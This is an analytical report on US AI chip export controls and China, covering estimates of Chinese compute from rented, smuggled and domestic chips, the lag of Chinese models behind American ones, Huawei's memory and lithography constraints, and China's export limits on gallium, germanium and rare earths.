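Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated it at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by counting known projects, including a large ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Malaysia, and adding an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to nine million, starting from the 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies own and allowing for what American laboratories rent. The top of that range is hard to believe, because Chinese companies would be using about half of the world's AI compute.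 The range is wide mainly because cloud companies disclose so little.

Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, because the chips in a run mostly exchange data with one another and can do that inside a single overseas data centre. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

If the new rule ended all overseas rental, China would lose 36% of the compute in the table. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, that would set its developers back about two and a half months. The actual loss should be smaller, because the rule has exemptions and BIS can grant licences.

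A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, tries to check the total by estimating how much compute China needs. It estimates that running models takes 237,000 H100-equivalents at any moment. It assumes that chips for this work are busy 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, and divides the sum by 20% to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

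The two totals agree almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation because the demand estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. It would be 5.6 million if the share were 10% and 1.9 million if it were 30%. The calculation also appears to count idle time twice, because the sum being divided already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the chips busy at a given moment, about 270,000 including training, by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

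### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It based this figure on two estimates, one from the chips that left legal supply chains and one from the chips on sale inside China.

The first method starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for.

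Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that left legal channels but never reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, though it suggests that most of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. If investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips, the true number is four times what they find. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

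The result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly because that is a typical detection rate for tax evasion. The main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a note gives 10–60%.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so many sellers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (2025) found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers smuggle in without using a reseller. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

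Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, then takes a weighted average of the two methods' results. This average has a narrower range than either method alone, which would be justified if the methods' errors were unrelated. But some cases appear in both methods, and both rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower because ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips (378,000 against Epoch AI's 466,000) and assumes they were slower on average. For 2025, it assumes more H100s, while Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, which are at least twice as fast. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to single cases. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro allegations became public.

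Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia will not repair them. But even at the median estimate, smuggling would have given China more compute than all its legal imports through 2025.

### What the forecasts for 2026 assumed

In October 2025, IFP calculated how much new compute the United States and China would obtain in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the B30A to China. It measured compute in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. IFP assumed that American companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents, China would make 167,000, and American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever China did not buy. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1.

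| What China obtains from American companies | China's new compute, in millions of B300-equivalents | US advantage if factories have spare capacity | US advantage if factories are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all chips, through smuggling | 0.44 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's chips | 1.30 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's chips | 2.12 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all chips | 3.27 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

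The percentages are relative to the number of chips that American companies planned to make before any sales to China. In the last case, China obtains slightly more compute than the United States if factories are full. IFP calls this case extreme because it would require companies such as Google to sell China their own chips, which they normally only rent out.

In these scenarios, if China smuggles in just 4% of American chips, the American advantage falls by almost two-thirds, because China makes so few chips itself. The result also depends on Chinese production, and with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output, the figure of 31 would fall to about 22.

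The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200, a Hopper chip. Blackwell chips can do faster, less precise calculations with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be 21-fold if developers used only 8-bit calculations and 49-fold if they made full use of 4-bit ones. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the ratio to 1.3–4.0 with only 8-bit calculations and 2.1–6.7 with full use of 4-bit ones.

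McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce that year. To avoid overstating the effect, he assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips that year, double his median estimate. China would then obtain more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

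Actual sales were far smaller than McGuire's figure of three million. At the May 2025 price of $40,000–55,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would equal about 44,000–60,000 H200s. If Chinese buyers paid half as much, the number could be as high as 120,000, or 4% of McGuire's figure. Some of those chips may have gone to data centres outside mainland China.

The forecasts were wrong because they treated US permission as the main limit on sales. IFP expected any Chinese restrictions to be brief or limited because Chinese companies needed the chips, and its H200 report noted that Beijing had not restricted that chip. Neither think tank claimed to predict actual sales, and their calculations would still apply if both governments allowed large shipments.

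Three million H200s would have affected the US lead far more than the number Nvidia actually sold to China. At the end of 2025, China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s, including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips but not rented ones. Huawei was on course to add the equivalent of about 880,000 more in 2026. Three million H200s would have doubled the combined total, which is equivalent to almost four months of growth at a ninefold yearly rate. The H200s that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October were equivalent to a week at most. Smuggling and overseas rental have each given Chinese developers far more compute than those sales.

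## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI or built a rival industry?

Supporters of the American chip controls argue that the controls hold back Chinese AI. Critics argue that they have given Huawei a protected market and will leave the United States with a stronger competitor. Both could be right, because the controls could hurt Chinese AI laboratories, which buy chips, while helping Huawei, which sells them. By most measurements from 2026, Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, with no clear sign that the gap had grown since 2023. Huawei's sales had risen quickly, but its chips still provided only a small fraction of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

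### The lag of Chinese models in months

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers models released up to December 2025, but several newer measurements include Chinese models from 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models.

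| Measured by | Follower | Leader | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese models | American models | General capability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | Five subjects | 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | Closed models | Hacking | 4–7 months |

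Epoch AI's own scores can also support a lag longer than four months. On its index, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of eight points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months.

The estimated lag depends on which US model is used for comparison, because scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. A straight line between the two US scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the lag about seven months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the 158 that GPT-5.5 scored when OpenAI released it three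 days later.

CAISI uses a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of questions, then draws trend lines through the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

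DeepSeek's own test results suggest a lag of only about two months. Its model did well on the public tests that DeepSeek chose to report, and CAISI also found it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science. The model did much worse on private questions, scoring 44% on a test of rewriting programs in another language, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can choose flattering tests, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance, although it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

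UK AISI tested AI models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. In the network attack, which requires long planning, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the network attack than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

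Like the earlier figures, these lags measure past progress. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. Chinese developers had not yet matched them, so the four-to-seven-month figure could not include how long that would take.

Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, revived the argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked K3 above the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

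Kimi K3's hacking results were far weaker, which shows that a model can match the frontier in one kind of programming and be well behind it in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

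The trend is also unclear. UK AISI found that open-weight models had been six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap had since narrowed. But Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that Epoch AI's general gap between open-weight and closed models had grown slightly, from three months to four.

### How a small lag can coexist with a large compute gap

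American companies had more than ten times China's installed compute in late 2025. If both countries had equally good algorithms and effective compute grew ninefold a year, a tenfold gap would put China about a year behind. At that growth rate, a lag of four to eight months implies only a two- to fourfold gap in effective compute.

Part of the difference comes from chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, which the tenfold figure leaves out. Countries also divide their chips differently. The American total serves several frontier laboratories and a huge number of users, so a tenfold national lead does not mean that each laboratory has ten times the compute of its Chinese rival. China's smaller supply is also divided. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that dozens of developers share it.

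Chinese companies have found ways to serve more users with the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives two examples. One is to answer many queries in a single batch, so that the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. The other is to split the work between chips suited to each part, since reading a user's request takes a lot of arithmetic and writing the reply takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

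Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted relative to American research towards saving compute, for example by compressing models. They also counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

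That increase amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and its cause is uncertain. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls and drew developers everywhere to language models. China's government was also promoting open-source software before 2022. Jin and colleagues report an association, which fits the theory that scarcity directs invention but does not prove it.

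**Copying.** A developer can also train its model to imitate a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer then benefits from the leader's experiments without having to run them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for that model's weak hacking results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, which would leave fewer hacking answers to copy. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

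**Publication.** Chinese developers use American open-source models and tools as well as their own. Once a company releases a model's parameters, outsiders can improve the model with their own chips. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, with the largest gains among small models. A country with few chips can therefore benefit from other people's compute, although American developers can use the same improvements.

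Chips still matter to Chinese developers. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. DeepSeek's choices support this claim, though a company that is behind has an incentive to blame its hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI reports that it went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

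A shortage of chips may also limit how widely companies can sell their models more than it limits how good the models are. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Weaker demand and lower prices could explain some of that difference. But serving as many customers as a rival takes a large stock of chips all year, while one good training run can be enough to match the rival's test scores.

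### Huawei's shortage of memory

Chinese chips have gained customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from about 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025, according to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

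Huawei's problem is supply, especially of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table shows where their memory comes from.

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
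| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and Huawei designed the 950PR for reading requests, the part of the work where slow memory does the least harm. The remaining third depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026.

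In September 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this could fall to about 1% in 2028 if Huawei had no foreign memory chips. In that case, Huawei's output would stay near one million H100-equivalents a year while Nvidia's rose from 23 million to almost 100 million.

These percentages hide some progress, because the 2026 figure includes foreign memory and slower substitutes. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM in both years, its share would double from about 0.5% to 1%. Epoch AI separates the gap into two parts:

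Nvidia's advantage in compute = its advantage in usable HBM × its advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM

This gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. CXMT is expanding fast enough to close most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, with 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth may be the fairer measure for running models.

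More smuggling would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

### SMIC's process and the lithography barrier

Huawei's chips are weaker partly because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production, at 7 nanometres, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030. Epoch AI also thinks China is unlikely to produce its own advanced lithography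 machines before then.

Huawei could make larger chips to compensate, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei cut its AI logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. At the example's defect density, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's actual yields at 7 nanometres were below 50% in 2025 and TSMC's were about 90%.

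Huawei's long-term answer is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. The machines that bond the layers mostly fall outside the export controls. Huawei reports that the first folded phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. An AI chip is much harder to fold because it is larger and runs hotter. If a stack needs two good dies and 70% of dies are good, 49% of stacks will be good, but if only 12% of dies are good, less than 2% of stacks will be, before counting bonding failures. Huawei plans its first folded AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser logic.

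Connecting more chips is another way to compensate for weak ones. Huawei plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Such systems can run some models well, particularly those whose parameters are divided among many chips that exchange only short messages. For other work, the chips spend more time waiting for data from distant parts of the system. Huawei's chip output also still limits how many systems it can sell.

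### More optimistic forecasts

Assessments of Huawei's chips worsened between 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman, also writing for Epoch AI, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. Nvidia's best chip was only three times as fast as Huawei's at 16-bit arithmetic, and the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing at 24% a year, compared with 13% elsewhere. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI puts the gap at almost seven times for 4-bit arithmetic and expects it to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Part of the change comes from the switch to 4-bit arithmetic, which newer Nvidia chips handle especially well.

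Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes, by contrast, have been too low. In 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's central assumption for Huawei was 400,000, and his deliberately aggressive one was 800,000. Epoch AI now thinks the aggressive figure was right. But much of that output used TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory, so it is better evidence of Huawei's skill at getting foreign parts than of China's ability to manufacture chips.

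Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a market analysis, predicts that Chinese AI processors will overcome the chip controls in 2027–28 and that the most advanced Chinese memory will do so in 2028. It reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That would be almost two-thirds of the Financial Times's full-year figure of $7.5 billion, so the two figures may cover different products.

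Futurum and Epoch AI disagree less than their dates suggest, because a country can stop depending on foreign suppliers and still make far fewer chips than it wants. In an optimistic calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be a large domestic industry, but its output would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

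Software could also improve faster than hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has benefited for years from demanding customers who find its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. As the controls push Chinese laboratories onto Huawei's chips, the laboratories find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI sees this as a real route to catching up but says it has barely begun, since Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

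### The supercomputer ban of 2015

Critics of the controls often cite an earlier case. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and almost three times Tianhe-2's speed.

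The case shows that refusing to sell China a component does not necessarily stop it from building the finished machine. It is much weaker evidence that the ban led China to develop its own processor. Engineers had been developing that line of processors for years, and a Chinese supercomputer used an earlier version in 2011. The ban may have brought the project more money and urgency, but the machine appeared only a year later, so work on it must have been well under way when the ban began.

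TaihuLight was also less impressive than its ranking. It scored below Tianhe-2 on a second standard test, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. The upgraded Tianhe-2, which used Chinese chips in place of Intel's, did not appear in the ranking until 2018.

AI chips are a harder case because China needs so many. A government can pay any price for 41,000 processors for a prestigious machine, even if most of the dies on each wafer fail, but Huawei needs millions of chips at a price that companies will pay. The current controls also restrict foreign manufacturing equipment, most of which Chinese fabs could still buy in 2016.

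### The argument between supporters and critics

McGuire argues for keeping the controls. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the main American advantage. Huawei cannot replace the chips that Nvidia does not sell to China, because even a hundredfold increase in its chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. The compute needed to train a frontier model has grown about fourfold a year, so on this view a shortage that Chinese developers can work around today will hurt them more as models grow.

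Supporters of the controls can also argue that China would have built a rival industry anyway. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, and Huawei released its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. When the US government offered to sell China better chips in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government restricted the imports. If it will protect Huawei from Nvidia whatever the US does, lifting the controls would give Chinese laboratories more compute without hurting Huawei much.

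Critics reply that the controls turned an official ambition into a commercial necessity. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Every customer that moves to Huawei brings it revenue and experience, and may not return to Nvidia. Jin and colleagues add that the controls may have encouraged the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which researchers in both countries now use at similar rates. The policy was meant to protect American leadership, but it could lead much of the world to build on Chinese models and, eventually, Chinese chips.

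Huang was the best-known advocate of this position. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us" and lobbied President Trump to allow sales of the H20, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion. Nvidia benefits if alarm about Huawei leads to more export licences, so its estimates of Huawei's strength deserve caution. But the argument about customers and software does not depend on Nvidia's motives, and Epoch AI accepts part of it even though it expects Huawei to stay behind.

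While chips are scarce, the controls cost American companies less than the lost Chinese sales suggest. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and puts the price of one current model at roughly $40,000. At that price, Nvidia's sales would total about $236 billion, and China would have spent $47–59 billion if it had still bought a fifth to a quarter of the chips. But other buyers were waiting for chips in 2026, so Nvidia could sell most of China's share to them instead. The loss would become real if supply caught up with demand.

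### Missing evidence, and what to look for by 2028 and 2030

Nobody can observe China without the controls. Juhász could compare French regions that Napoleon's blockade protected to different degrees, but the chip controls apply to all of China at once. Comparing China with the United States is a poor substitute, because the two differed in many other ways after 2022.

By a rough calculation, if China had kept buying 20–25% of Nvidia's computing power, it would have gained 4.6–5.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at least five times what Huawei will make. The controls have therefore probably deprived China of much more compute than its domestic industry has replaced, provided that Beijing would have allowed the purchases. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to detect, because if effective compute grows ninefold a year, doubling China's would shorten its lag by just under four months,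 about the difference between the lowest and highest lags measured in 2026.

Later evidence should be more informative, because the stockpiled memory will be gone and Huawei's plans will have met their deadlines.

| Year | Would support the claim that the controls slow China | Would support the claim that they built a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's computing power | Huawei makes more than 10% |
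| 2028 | Chinese models fall a year or more behind on private tests | A Chinese laboratory trains a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips |
| 2030 | SMIC is still at about 5 nanometres | Chinese fabs use Chinese-made advanced lithography machines |
| 2030 | Huawei postpones its folded AI chip or makes few of them | Huawei makes more than 18 million H100-equivalents a year |
| 2030 | Huawei still cannot meet demand inside China | Buyers outside China choose Huawei when they could have Nvidia |

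Some outcomes would support both claims. Chinese models could fall further behind until 2028 while Huawei learns to make the chips that let them catch up after 2030, much as French weavers paid more for yarn while the spinning mills grew. A lag that stays near six months would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that compute matters less than McGuire thinks or that Chinese labs still get enough of it from smuggled and rented chips.

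## China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China restricts exports of metals that few other countries refine, much as the United States restricts exports of chips that China cannot make in large numbers. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties, and refines about 90% of them. It also produces almost all new gallium, which is used in lasers and power electronics.

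Since 2023, China has responded to American chip controls by limiting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. These limits could slow AI development abroad by leaving factories short of materials, or they could help China by persuading Washington to relax its chip controls. By December 2026, there was more evidence that Washington had made concessions than that shortages had reduced the production of AI hardware.

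### The embargo of 2010

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, officially to combat illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China's rare earth shipments to Japan then stopped, and Japan released the captain. China never officially called the stoppage a ban, according to *Chained to China*, a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

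The wider export limits lasted until 2015, when China removed its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices rose tenfold for some rare earths and 45-fold for cerium. By comparison, the 1974 oil shock roughly quadrupled oil prices.

High prices did not bring new supply quickly. The Australian company Lynas opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, six years after the Malaysian government approved it. California's Mountain Pass mine, once the world's main source of rare earths, shut down when its owner went bankrupt and did not reopen until 2018.

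Many manufacturers found ways to use less instead. A South Korean company, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnet, and its application mentioned the recent price rise. Alfaro and colleagues tested whether such inventions were most common in the industries that the shortage hit hardest. They measured each industry's exposure as

exposure = sum over elements of (amount the industry needs × difficulty of replacing the element)

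The amount includes rare earths in the parts an industry buys, and the difficulty runs from 0 to 100. The economists then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. They used the language model GPT-4 to match each patent to an industry and identify inventions that reduced the use of rare earths or replaced them.

More and less exposed industries had followed similar trends before 2010. Afterwards, an industry outside China that was one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, relative to the years before the shock. The export gains were largest in Europe and Japan, and the estimate for the United States was too imprecise to show any gain. Inside China, where rare earths remained plentiful, the more exposed industries had no clear advantage in either patents or exports.

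Inventors concentrated on rare earths, the scarce input, whereas in the British cotton industry they had concentrated on the plentiful one. The theory of directed technical change predicts a focus on the scarce input when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, as it is for rare earths in many industries.

Demand for electric cars and wind turbines might also explain the patents, since both use rare earth magnets. Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for demand and subsidies, and found that the surge in patenting ended after China lifted its limits, which lasting growth in green demand would not explain. But comparing industries cannot show that any country was better off for losing its supply, so they built a trade model to estimate the effect on countries. In the model, countries outside China suffer considerable losses if technology is fixed, but those losses almost disappear once innovation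 is included, and China keeps a modest gain. They chose the strength of one effect in the model to match the observed patents, so those patents are not an independent test of the model.

The Japanese government also spent 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from over 90% to 60%, but this took about 15 years. China also learned from the episode that smuggling had weakened its export limits, so it reduced the number of rare earth producers from more than 100 to six by 2016 and later wrote a general export control law.

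### Where the metals enter AI hardware

An AI processor is mostly silicon, so these metals matter more in the equipment around it and in the machines that make it.

| Material | Main uses in AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, and chips that convert electrical power |
| Germanium | The core of optical fibre, and some silicon-germanium chips |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers for the fastest links between servers |
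| Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium | Magnets in disk drives and in the motors of chipmaking machines |
| Cerium | Polishing compounds for wafers and lenses |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings inside the machines that etch chips |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for long-distance optical fibre |

The world uses very little gallium and germanium. Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026) gives S&P Global's estimates of world demand in 2025 for all uses, about 1,000 tonnes of gallium and 343 tonnes of germanium. A shipping container holds roughly 20 tonnes, so a year's germanium would fit in fewer than 20 containers. Gallium cost about $2,100 a kilogram in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026). At that price, the world's yearly gallium would cost about $2.1 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's expected AI chip sales in 2026.

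An AI company could therefore pay ten times the old price for these metals and hardly notice. Losing access to them would be a bigger problem, because a factory cannot make an indium phosphide laser without indium phosphide. Supply also responds slowly to price. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium of refining zinc, so a smelter will not process much more ore just to obtain them.

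### From licences to a truce

China's recent export controls began with licences for gallium and germanium. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes them as largely a warning, meant to show that Beijing could hurt American supply chains without doing much damage to the world economy.

| In effect or announced | Chinese measure | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
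| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for certain products of indium, tungsten and three other metals | Causing delays in June 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods with traces of Chinese ones | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

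USCC links the first two measures to American semiconductor controls, and the February and April 2025 measures to American tariffs. A licence requirement lets officials slow exports without banning them. Applicants may also have to name their customers, which helps Beijing learn which foreign industries depend on Chinese exports.

The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. A company outside China would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The usual threshold in American dual-use rules is 25%. On a $150 million lithography machine, 0.1% is $150,000. China would also have reviewed exports of rare earths case by case if they were for making advanced logic and memory chips, or the machines that produce them.

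President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a one-year truce. China paused the October rules and, a few days later, the ban on sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reports that the licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in place.

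China added more controls despite the truce. In January 2026 it restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan, which by a Japanese official's estimate makes about 15% of the world's advanced rare earth magnets and alloys. An analyst in TRT Haber's *Stratejik ham maddede küresel arz endişesi* said Chinese exports of gallium and germanium to Japan then fell to zero for the first months of the year. In June China put ten American companies on its export control list, two weeks after the United States expanded its own list of Chinese military companies.

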